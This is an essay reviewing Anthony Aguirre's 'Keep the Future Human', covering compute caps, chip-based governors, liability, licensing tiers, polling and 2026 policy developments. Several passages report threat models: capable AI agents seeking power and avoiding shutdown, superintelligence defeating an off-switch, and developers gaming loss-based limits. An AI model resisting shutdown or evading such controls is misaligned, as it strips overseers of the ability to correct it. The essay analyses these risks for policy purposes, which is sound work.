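# Keep the Future Human's call to action for citizens, workers and policymakers

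## The essay and its closing appeal

*Keep the Future Human* is a March 2025 essay in which the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that humanity should decide not to build artificial intelligence that can replace it. Aguirre is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who has published on cosmology, gravitation and statistical mechanics, and is a creator of the forecasting platform Metaculus. According to the biography on the essay's home page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, he is also a co-founder and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI is a nonprofit best known for its March 2023 open letter, which asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. FLI runs the essay's website, and Aguirre's colleagues there commented on the manuscript. He writes in the essay's *Acknowledgements* that the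 opinions are his own and not FLI's official position, but that the two are compatible.

Aguirre posted the first version of the essay in November 2023 under the title *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. The version dated 5 March 2025 is the fourth on the preprint server arXiv. SSRN, another preprint server, holds a parallel 62-page copy of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), posted on 17 November 2023 and last revised on 6 March 2025. The overall argument stayed the same, but its terms changed. In 2023 Aguirre wrote of "superhuman general-purpose AI" behind a single Gate, and his plan consisted almost entirely of limits on computation. By 2025 there were two Gates, to AGI (artificial general intelligence) and to superintelligence, and he had added liability rules, safety licences and a much longer account of what to build instead. The 2023 text ended by saying that humanity should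 not develop such AI now and perhaps not ever, while the 2025 text ends with the goal in its title, keeping the future human.

Aguirre writes for general readers as well as specialists. According to its reading guide, Keep the Future Human takes two to three hours to read in full and its executive summary takes ten minutes. The early chapters explain what a neural network is. He also advises those in charge of national security, and in a footnote he says he is baffled by venture capitalists who would welcome AGI, since it would eat their start-ups "as a snack". In another footnote, he writes that nearly all of humanity is outside the discussion, and that the people AGI would affect should demand to be included if nobody invites them.

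### AGI, the Gates and Tool AI

Aguirre defines AGI as a single system with high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Many writers use the term more broadly, for any machine that can do most of what a person can do, but most of his proposals depend on the narrower definition. A system has high autonomy if it can carry out long or consequential tasks without significant human oversight, as a financial trading bot does. It has high generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, as does GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It has high intelligence if it matches human experts at the things it does best, as does AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. None of these three systems is AGI, because each lacks at least one of the other properties. To illustrate AGI, Aguirre pictures a chief executive whose AGI aide gives such consistently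 good advice that the executive's job comes to consist of clicking "yes, go ahead".

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people and human organisations across nearly all tasks. Keep the Future Human compares a person in charge of it to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the two differ so much in speed and range of action that the word "control" does not apply. Closing the Gates means preventing both AGI and superintelligence through binding limits. The essay's precedent for such restraint is that armies have not bred cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, although they probably could.

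Aguirre uses the term Tool AI for systems that stay under meaningful human control because they lack, or are limited in, at least one of the three properties. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, qualifies because it is extremely capable but can do only one thing. Tool AI can still be dangerous, as a chainsaw is, but Aguirre notes that a chainsaw is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger. He concedes in a footnote that developers who push hard on one property tend to raise the others, and that a very capable and general system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. Keeping AI within this category would therefore take deliberate engineering, despite commercial incentives to go beyond it.

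### The last chapter

*The choice before us*, the tenth and final chapter of Keep the Future Human, takes only a few minutes to read. It opens in ice-age Europe some 40,000 years ago, when humans last shared the Earth with other minds that talked and made technology. Aguirre writes that the Neanderthals went extinct "wholly or in part" through human efforts. His 2023 wording, "probably wholly or in part", was better, because archaeologists still dispute the causes. The comparison illustrates displacement vividly but provides little evidence about AI, since it rests on one contested case between two closely related species.

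If nothing changes, he writes, people may at best become rich and idle, "spoiled children" whose machines think, plan and create for them. More likely, he believes, machines will also take over exploitation, manipulation and war. He finds it more than plausible that humans will lose their place as the architects of civilisation altogether. He rejects this course, arguing that people already have AI that competes with them and do not need to build AI they cannot compete with. Hard global limits could hold general capability at roughly human level while leaving room for a large industry. Humanity could still decide to go further later, given strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue.

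The chapter lists no tasks for readers and names no bill to support or official to write to. Aguirre comes closest to telling individuals what to do in a short author's note, which follows the chapter on the website but is not in the preprint. He asks readers to examine critically the story that AGI "must" be built or cannot be stopped, because that story disempowers people, and he hopes they will join him in calling for a human future. Starting with beliefs makes sense on his account of the problem, since people who think an outcome is settled do not organise against it. But he gives readers who already agree with him little guidance on what to do.

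### The argument behind the appeal

The appeal depends on a chain of claims from the earlier chapters, starting with the prediction that, on the present path, AI will replace people or slip out of their control. Aguirre gives several reasons for this prediction. Nobody knows how to make an advanced system reliably obedient or make it care about people, and almost any capable agent with a goal will find it useful to gather power and avoid being shut down. A perfectly obedient AGI would also be dangerous, because rival states would see it as a threat to their existence and would try to steal or destroy it. Even in peacetime, competition would push managers and generals to hand over one decision after another to AI. The objection that researchers will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want, answers only the first of these reasons. It is common enough that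 about ten minutes of an FLI podcast episode on the essay, Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), were about why alignment is not sufficient.

Aguirre is bolder in his main text than in his notes. He writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", and cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that a controller needs roughly as many degrees of freedom as the thing it controls. In a footnote, he explains that he wrote "approaches" because the formal results have not had the vetting that pure mathematics gets, and because some quite different kind of AI might have provable safety properties. The law also requires fewer degrees of freedom of a controller who cares about only a few outcomes, such as whether a machine can be switched off, though a superintelligent machine might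 find many ways to defeat the switch. Elsewhere Aguirre allows that a world of powerful uncontrolled AI might be good for people, though it would no longer be theirs. These arguments make a strong case that racing toward AGI is reckless, but they do not quite justify the phrase "almost inevitably", which the home page of Keep the Future Human applies to human replacement.

The closing chapter then calls the notion that AGI and superintelligence are inevitable "a choice masquerading as fate". It argues that the only known way to make powerful general AI is to run enormous, expensive computations, and people can decline to run them. This answers the view that technology advances by its own momentum. It is harder to answer someone who accepts that everybody together could stop but expects that nobody will, because each fears the others. Aguirre describes that trap himself and finds an example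 of escape from it in the late Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union came to see that nuclear winter would ruin even an attacker who met no retaliation, and serious arms reduction followed.

His third claim is that Tool AI can yield almost everything people want from AGI. Narrow systems already exceed humans at their own tasks, and with little computation. AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Scientists with powerful tools could speed up medicine and physics without a data centre full of artificial scientists. Aguirre accepts that cures for all diseases would take longer, and he considers that a real loss. But he thinks waiting is the better choice, because almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits later, whereas a failed rush might leave nobody to enjoy them. Many of those who would miss out are people who are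 old or seriously ill now. How to weigh their loss against a risk to everybody depends on how large one thinks that risk is, so the third claim depends heavily on the first.

In an endorsement on the essay's home page, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reduces the essay to three propositions: creating AGI is suicidal, people are doing it for the benefits, and they can have the benefits without it. "So let's not", he concludes. His summary leaves out the two claims on which a call to action most depends, that limits can be enforced and that somebody will want to enforce them. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the essay a vital path forward. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier calls it the most actionable approach to AI, which fits Aguirre's proposals to legislators much better than his proposals to the reader.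 FLI chose these endorsements for display, so they are poor evidence of what sceptics thought of the essay.

Aguirre's enforcement plan relies on the scarcity of advanced chips. Only a handful of companies make them, so governments could cap the computation behind an AI system and check that developers comply. The home page describes his measures as "politically feasible" and possible with present technology. He is more guarded in the essay, where he calls such a scheme quite challenging to set up at short notice but doable. He also expects caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

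That admission bears on an objection to slowing AI that predates the 2025 essay. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, building up unused potential that critics call an overhang. When the pause ends or somebody breaks it, AI capability may jump rather than rise gradually, which would give people less time to react and a misaligned system a better chance to do harm. Aguirre replies, in effect, that regulators could tighten the cap as algorithms improve and should lift it only in return for strong safety guarantees. This works as long as the regime holds. If it collapses after some years, the objection applies again, and he offers only his judgement that the time gained would leave humanity far better placed than it is now.

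### Who is to choose

In the chapter on how to avoid AGI, Aguirre supposes that the desire to stop were widespread and powerful because people had come to understand AGI as "power-absorbing rather than power-granting", and he bases his measures on that supposition. In a footnote, he writes that this understanding will most likely require either an intense effort by education and advocacy groups or a pretty significant disaster caused by AI, and that he hopes for the former. He had made a similar point in 2023, writing that political will could come from widespread understanding of the consequences or, "much worse", from evidence of them. He also admitted then that his plan lay outside the window of discourse at the time, a remark that the 2025 text omits.

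Even apart from the harm, a disaster would be a poor way to bring about restraint, because officials who blamed a rival's system for it might well conclude that they needed a stronger one of their own. That leaves persuasion, and the question of whom to persuade. The essay's last full sentence is "Humanity must *choose*", but humanity has no procedure for choosing, and on Aguirre's own analysis no company or country can stop by itself while its competitors carry on. He answers that governments must restrain the companies from outside and then agree among themselves to hold back. At a minimum, the United States and China must each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and a treaty with strong verification must then assure each that the other is not cheating. In practice, then, the "we" of the closing chapter is the leadership of two states, with other governments joining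 the agreement and everyone else acting through them.

Aguirre has two mechanisms in mind for how wider concern might move those leaders, and he does not clearly separate them. In one, officials come to fear for their own position. He points out that if humanity loses control to AI, the Communist Party loses control of China and the American government loses control of the United States. The Cold War example fits this mechanism, in which the public plays a minor part. It also requires both governments to see the danger the same way. Nuclear winter would have starved either side whatever its leaders believed about their own competence, but a government confident that its engineers can control AGI will still think it can win the race.

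In the other mechanism, voters become alarmed and press their representatives to act. The appeal to readers depends on this mechanism, and Aguirre's own footnotes show how much can go wrong with it. He observes that companies profess support for reasonable regulation but oppose nearly every particular instance, as most AI companies did with SB 1047, a California safety bill that he considers quite mild. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law, and it still does not forbid the development of AGI. Voters in China have no comparable way to press their government. Public alarm may be necessary for a binding decision in a democracy, but it has to survive lobbying, legislative delay and then negotiation with a government that answers to a different public or to none. Aguirre believes there may be only years to do all this. He urges the people whom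 AGI would affect to demand a place in the decision, but does not specify whom they should demand it from.

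## What the essay asks governments to do

Aguirre gives governments far more precise instructions than he gives citizens. In the eighth chapter and the appendices of Keep the Future Human, he proposes four measures: official accounting of the computation behind AI systems, caps on that computation, heavier liability for developers of AGI, and licences that become harder to get as systems become more dangerous. He distinguishes between what governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and what they must manage, the powerful general AI that already exists. A prohibition needs clear definitions, and it must apply internationally because a developer can escape a national ban by moving. The rules for managing existing AI can be national and leave some grey areas.

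### From an American pause to an international agency

In Aguirre's example of how to close the Gates, the US executive branch first cites national security and asks all companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips to halt any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. No AI system had used that much computation by March 2025, so the request would have stopped future runs above that limit without affecting existing products. The US government then urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift its own pause if they refuse.

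Keep the Future Human proposes that, within about a year, a US agency open a register of all training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the cap. Chip makers would build verification into their hardware. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would then need regular permission to keep computing, granted by a remote "governor", which by default is the company that sold the chips. This is possible because each chip can hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages. The governor could license a fixed amount of computation and switch a model off by withholding the next permission. It could also locate a chip by timing its reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than a millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away.

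Keep the Future Human next asks the United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips to negotiate an agreement. The agreement would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Members would hold their chip makers to rules at least as strict as the American ones, and use export controls to keep the best hardware from countries that stay out. Eventually the chips would report directly to the agency, and the limits it agrees with its members would be legally binding in each member country. The agency could later lower or raise the cap.

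Aguirre would have governments count all computation that could have affected an output, going back to the last point at which a person significantly changed the input. The total for a small model that learned from a larger model's answers would therefore include the computation used to train both models. Otherwise a developer could pass a giant model off as a small one.

A separate cap limits an AI's running speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computation. About 50,000 of these chips would reach the limit at their rated speed. A cluster running at the limit would perform 10²⁷ operations, the total cap, in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Because the total cap covers everything that goes into an output, an AI running at full speed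 on one unbroken chain of its own reasoning would reach it in less than four months, unless a person stepped in to redirect it.

### Liability, licences and an Apollo project

Aguirre expects regulation to take years, so he asks legislatures to begin with liability, which they can clarify without detailed technical standards. They would classify building and operating AGI as "abnormally dangerous", as American law already does with explosives. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if nobody proves fault. Joint and several liability lets a victim recover from any of the companies responsible, which then divide the cost among themselves. This suits AI because one firm may train a model, another adapt it and a third run it. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a halt to dangerous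 training.

Developers could return to ordinary fault-based liability by qualifying for a safe harbour. Most safe harbours would require a safety case, a documented argument that the system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve it. One safe harbour would require only credible estimates of computation, and would cover models that use at most a tenth of what the caps allow, which means at most 10²⁶ FLOP for training.

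Aguirre hopes that companies facing such liability would not build AGI until they could make it trustworthy. Some might build it anyway, since a company can't lose more than it owns and courts may not be working after a catastrophe. He accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm, and wants regulators to do that through licences in five risk tiers. The tiers depend on how many of his three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree.

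| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove |
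| RT-4 | Above either computation cap | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap | Forbidden on the same terms |

Under this scheme, a government bans models above the caps but can license AGI below them. That is milder than Aguirre's conclusion that "we must not build AGI". In practice, the scheme would also block AGI as long as no developer can guarantee that the risk is bounded and the regulator refuses weaker evidence.

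*Keep the Future Human* also asks the US government to fund an "Apollo project" for secure and controllable AI. Its engineers would develop the on-chip controls that the caps require, as well as methods for proving mathematically that a system has features such as a working off-switch. They would also rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form, while science agencies funded research that uses AI tools. The essay prefers this to a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which it argues would hardly speed up a field that already receives heavy investment and would provoke China to start its own.

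### How long a cap would last

Aguirre expects caps on computation to erode. He cites a study in which the same performance cost about 30% less each year, so the rules would reach ever smaller clusters and perhaps single chips. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance also fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. After three years at that rate, a given amount of computation would achieve what had taken about 16 times as much (2.5³). To hold capability at the level that 10²⁷ FLOP allowed in the first year, a regulator would then have to cut the cap to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre concedes that a limit on computation would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved this fast.

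His answer is to keep lowering the cap, but each cut brings more firms under supervision and may outlaw models already in use. Further cuts would therefore become politically harder as the need for them grew.

The delay from a cap might also be short. In December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Aguirre's cap would not have restricted these models. If legislators had set the computation safe harbour at the highest level he allows, Anthropic could also have avoided strict liability for them by submitting an estimate.

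His counting rules would catch some of what the usual totals leave out. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the first stage of training took 90–99% of the computation when officials drafted the EU's AI Act. It adds that developers now rely heavily on synthetic data and on learning from other models, which existing rules often miss. Even so, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, infers that unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than drafters of international agreements had assumed. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic said "most" and that its largest models may well need more.

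Aguirre foresaw that computation might become largely irrelevant, and that governments would then have to regulate by risk or capability. Capability is harder to measure than computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this measure misses the capability that reinforcement learning adds afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, yet scored 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's composite of capability tests, so a limit on loss could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. A developer could also worsen its loss on purpose at almost no commercial cost. Cheating is much harder when the chips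 themselves count the computation, which is still a good reason to keep a cap on computation alongside other limits.

### Where the requests stood in December 2026

Outsiders could not say with confidence whether any model had passed 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov had estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a model he took to be Anthropic's Mythos 5. After Anthropic's disclosure, he used 3 × 10²⁶ for its Fable 5 and guessed that the company's next big run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Aguirre's register would replace these estimates with reported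 figures.

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times Aguirre's threshold for registration. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. The three laws require developers to disclose their safety practices, but none caps computation or requires a licence. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Aguirre's. Sacks objects that this would burden smaller developers.

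Anthropic also made the proposal closest to Aguirre's on licensing. Its draft bill would have the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Aguirre would require approval before any model in his upper tiers is released to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejects strict, joint liability. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses a passage in which Amodei says companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, each according to its fault. Amodei is stricter than Aguirre on one point. He would not let a company escape liability by complying with AI legislation, whereas Aguirre would eventually make compliance a safe harbour.

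Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, does ask for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, and Anthropic has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers a sequence close to Aguirre's. The United States would pause first, to gain time and show China that it was serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if China insisted on racing. An American pause would cover most of the hardware, since 72% of the world's AI computing capacity installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Smuggling makes those shares less certain. Stewart (2026), in an earlier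 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, points to trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia, the kind of smuggling that location checks would expose.

The only progress between governments was that the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Four days earlier, President Trump had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Aguirre's sequence begins with the American president, so Trump's position blocks it at the first step. The home page of Keep the Future Human uses the phrase "politically feasible",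 but the executive summary calls political and social will the "key missing ingredient", which was the more accurate description in 2025 and still is.

### Closing a Gate that AI has begun to pass

Aguirre wanted to hold general capability at roughly the human level, and AI has already passed that level in some fields. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Superhuman ability in mathematics would not by itself open a Gate, because Aguirre accepts narrow tools that beat every expert at one task. That allowance does not extend to general models. He had already rated o3 strong in intelligence in March 2025, and its generality would put it in tier RT-2.

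The remaining property was autonomy. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anybody can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser by itself, for about $1,000 each. A regulator could reasonably place the strongest systems of late 2026 in RT-3, the tier for AGI. Their developers could object that Aguirre requires a general model to match experts across a broad range of tasks, and that performance is still uneven.

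If the regulator is right, closing the Gate to AGI means restricting systems that people already use. Aguirre's plan could do this for a model on a company's own servers, because a judge can order a halt and a governor can withhold permission to compute. Those powers would have little effect on a model that thousands of people have downloaded and can run on small clusters. Such a model could never get an RT-3 licence either, since its users could remove the kill switch. Closing the Gate to superintelligence would still mean banning something that no one has built, but 10²⁷ FLOP is a much less reliable threshold for that Gate than it was when Aguirre chose the number.

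## What is asked of voters, workers, researchers and AI-company staff

Governments will not carry out Aguirre's plan unless somebody presses them to. In Keep the Future Human, he describes at length what AGI would do to voters and workers, and he sets out an ambitious programme for researchers. He hardly mentions the people employed to build AI, though others asked a great deal of them in 2026.

### Voters

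Aguirre writes in his executive summary that "overwhelming majorities" would like companies to develop AI more cautiously and at a slower pace. He adds that they oppose AI that would outsmart humans, take their jobs, fill their culture with machine-made content and concentrate power in a few corporations. He urges readers to work through their governments to take control of a decision that now rests with "a few CEOs in Silicon Valley", but he does not suggest that they make AI a condition of their vote.

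In Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre calls present institutions slow, often captured by special interests and increasingly distrusted, and he cites a Gallup poll showing that American trust in them has fallen since 2000. He hopes AI can help repair them. A resident might "talk to a city" by questioning a system that had gathered the views and needs of millions of people, and other systems might mediate disputes between hostile groups. He writes that current AI could do this work but that the market will not supply the tools. Somebody would have to pay for them, build them and win the public's trust in them within the few years he thinks remain. Until those tools exist, voters have only the ordinary means of influence.

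In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely US voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. The institute conducted the poll on 19 and 20 February 2026, shortly before it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of principles from a coalition it had convened.

| Subject | Statement in line with the declaration | Opposing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approach | AI serves people, who stay in charge; society limits concentrated power, protects children and privacy, and holds companies accountable (80%) | AI moves fast without heavy rules; safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide (10%) |
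| Control | People decide what to delegate and can stop a system (77%) | AI gets more independence, for speed and scale (11%) |
| Power | Society prevents monopolies and shares the benefits broadly (69%) | Concentration is natural, and policy should not punish size (16%) |
| Relationships | AI should not replace family, friends, faith or community, and children need extra protection (73%) | AI may be a tutor, coach or companion if users want it (15%) |
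| Responsibility | Builders answer for harm, under clear safety standards (72%) | The law targets real negligence and fraud, with light oversight and safe harbours (15%) |

The respondents also rated individual principles. The one closest to Aguirre's appeal would ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. 69% of respondents agreed with this principle and 9% disagreed.

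Sampling error can't explain such gaps. Trump voters preferred the first overall statement by 73% to 14%, and 89% of Harris voters chose it. The poll's stated margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, whereas a simple random sample of this size would have a margin of about 3.1 at the usual 95% confidence level, which suggests that, after weighting, the poll was about as precise as a random sample of 435 people. FLI gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, some of which asked about politicians who do not exist.

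The wording is a bigger problem. Paired statements avoid people's tendency to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, but the result then depends on how the two sides are written. The first overall statement combines half a dozen attractive aims and mentions no drawbacks. Someone who cares only about protecting children would probably choose it, and so would someone who wants to stop AGI. Aguirre concedes that his plan would delay cures for disease, and mentioning that delay in the cautious statement would have made the test harder. The pair on responsibility puts "safe harbors" on the losing side, although his own liability scheme depends on them.

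The poll supports Aguirre's general claim that Americans want AI under human control. It is weaker evidence for his specific measures, since none of the published results cover a cap on computation or a ban on AGI below the level of superintelligence. FLI calls the findings "a clear mandate for policymakers", but it reports no question on whether AI would change how people vote, which legislators would want to know.

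Concern about extinction may change few votes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships. The foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, has endorsed the declaration, so it had no obvious motive to play the fear down. The two findings are compatible, because a person can agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

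The ranking may have changed since. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of attention in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation and calls from AI executives for a slowdown. Such attention can fade before an election, and the other side has money to spend on campaigns. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes well-funded political action committees, backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump, that accuse AI safety groups of impeding American progress.

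### Workers

Aguirre has the most to say to people worried about their jobs. He argues that AGI attracts companies because it "can directly, one-for-one, replace workers", whereas weaker AI mostly makes them more productive. AI companies expect employers to pay thousands of dollars a year to replace an employee, which is more than the employee would pay for a productivity tool. Labour accounts for a substantial share of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, so replacing even part of that labour would be worth trillions. He points out that OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work", and that Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, has asked founders for AI agents that "automate the work entirely".

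In a footnote, *Keep the Future Human* gives readers a test for their own jobs. An employer could replace with AI anyone who works at a computer, deals little in person with people outside the organisation and bears no legal responsibility to outsiders. An insurance claims clerk would probably meet all three conditions, but a notary would not.

Aguirre's economic case for closing the Gates draws on models by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators. In these models, as firms automate parts of a job, the worker gets more done and wages rise. Past a certain point, output keeps growing but wages collapse, because firms no longer need the worker. Aguirre concludes that a world without AGI would get the productivity gains without the collapse in wages. But the turning point depends on how much work firms automate, and several Tool AI systems together might automate enough to reach it. He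 seems to recognise this, since he expects "huge labor displacement" over a period of years even with the Gates closed.

Keep the Future Human proposes some form of universal basic income or universal basic assets, and a cultural shift toward rewarding work that is hard to automate. Under a scheme called "data dignity", people whose writing, images or feedback train an AI system would automatically receive royalties. Governments could also put part of their tax revenue from AI companies into a fund that holds shares in those companies and pays dividends to the public. The paper notes that only some governments will be able to do this. A translator who loses work in a country with no large AI company to tax would get little from a national fund. The paper mentions a single fund owned by all humans, but only as a more radical idea.

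Legislatures and companies would have to carry out all of these policies. Aguirre sets no task for workers and does not discuss trade unions, several of which later endorsed the declaration. This omission is strange because his argument implies that workers should act early. Employees can bargain while an employer needs them, and AGI as he describes it would end that need. Workers would especially need to organise to win data royalties, which he says would require legal action and new norms. A single illustrator or call-centre worker can hardly force either on a large company. If the Seismic Foundation is right about what worries the public, jobs are also the best issue for turning general approval into political pressure.

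### Researchers

Aguirre recalls that AI was mostly academic and driven by curiosity until a few years ago. Private investment grew rapidly from around 2018, overtook public funding and turned the field into an engineering and product business. Researchers, he writes, "while relevant, are no longer in charge of the process". Appeals to scientific conscience will therefore not be enough. He makes no such appeals and never asks researchers to refuse to work on more capable systems.

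*Keep the Future Human* asks researchers for technical work that would make limits on AI enforceable and Tool AI trustworthy. This includes work on the chip security features that its proposed computation caps require and on the science behind the guarantees in a safety case. A guarantee here means a number for the probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. Aviation and other safety-critical industries already publish such figures.

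Such numbers are hard for AI agents to achieve because errors accumulate. In a 20-step task, he notes, each step must be 97% reliable for the whole to succeed even half the time. To succeed 99.9% of the time, an agent could fail at only about one step in 20,000, if the failures were independent. A few hundred trials cannot establish a rate that low, so researchers would also need some understanding of why the system works.

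Formal verification could supply it. Researchers would write a program and a precise statement about it, such as that a person can always shut it down, and then prove the statement mathematically. They can already do this for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre expects AI that writes proofs to extend the method to the software wrapped around an AI model and perhaps to the model itself. AI systems have since improved at mathematics, so that forecast looks better than it did in March 2025. Deciding what to prove may be harder. A proof that a switch stops a program on one server doesn't show that no copy is running on another. "Alignment with human values", which he would require of licensed AGI, has no agreed mathematical definition.

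He also wants modular systems that people can inspect. Developers would connect many limited components and ordinary software instead of training one enormous network, and would keep the messages between components readable even where a private code would be faster. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple, among others, have worked out versions of this idea. No component would be close to AGI, although the whole system could be capable and general. Aguirre argues that the caps would help by making a single giant network less practical. But a modular design does not by itself keep a system weak. As he explains in an earlier chapter, developers already combine models, tools and connecting software to make AI more powerful.

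Aguirre hoped that the US government would fund this work. Canada and Germany have since committed more than $200 million to LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that develops what it calls safe-by-design AI. Its founder is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning whom Aguirre names among the proponents of formal guarantees. Bengio has also asked researchers to stop working for the leading AI companies, a request that Aguirre did not make.

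### Staff at AI companies

Keep the Future Human contains no direct appeal to AI-company employees. Aguirre tries to influence the companies through their leaders, chiefly with liability rules. He wants executives and board members to be personally liable because lawsuits take years and tend to end in fines too small to matter to such companies. Employees would feel this pressure only through their managers' decisions. In a footnote, he adds that many firms developing AI tools fail to see that AGI would eventually displace them too, and that if they saw this, "they might push on those Gates a bit less". The chapter list for the Future of Life Institute's March 2025 podcast on the essay includes about three minutes on AI companies' incentives and nothing specifically on their staff.

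Aguirre is unlikely to have overlooked AI-company staff. In June 2024, nine months before he published the essay, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of them was Carroll Wainwright, who co-founded the forecasting platform Metaculus with Aguirre. Two of Aguirre's observations also suggest that staff have unusual power. He writes that the companies employ thousands of the best technical people at "unheard of salaries", which implies that these people would be hard to replace. He also writes that the companies know things the public does not, and some of their staff must know those things too.

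### Whether to stay or leave

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the start of his statement, in which he accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff understood it well, but believed that no rival would be as responsible as they were, so they had to get there first.

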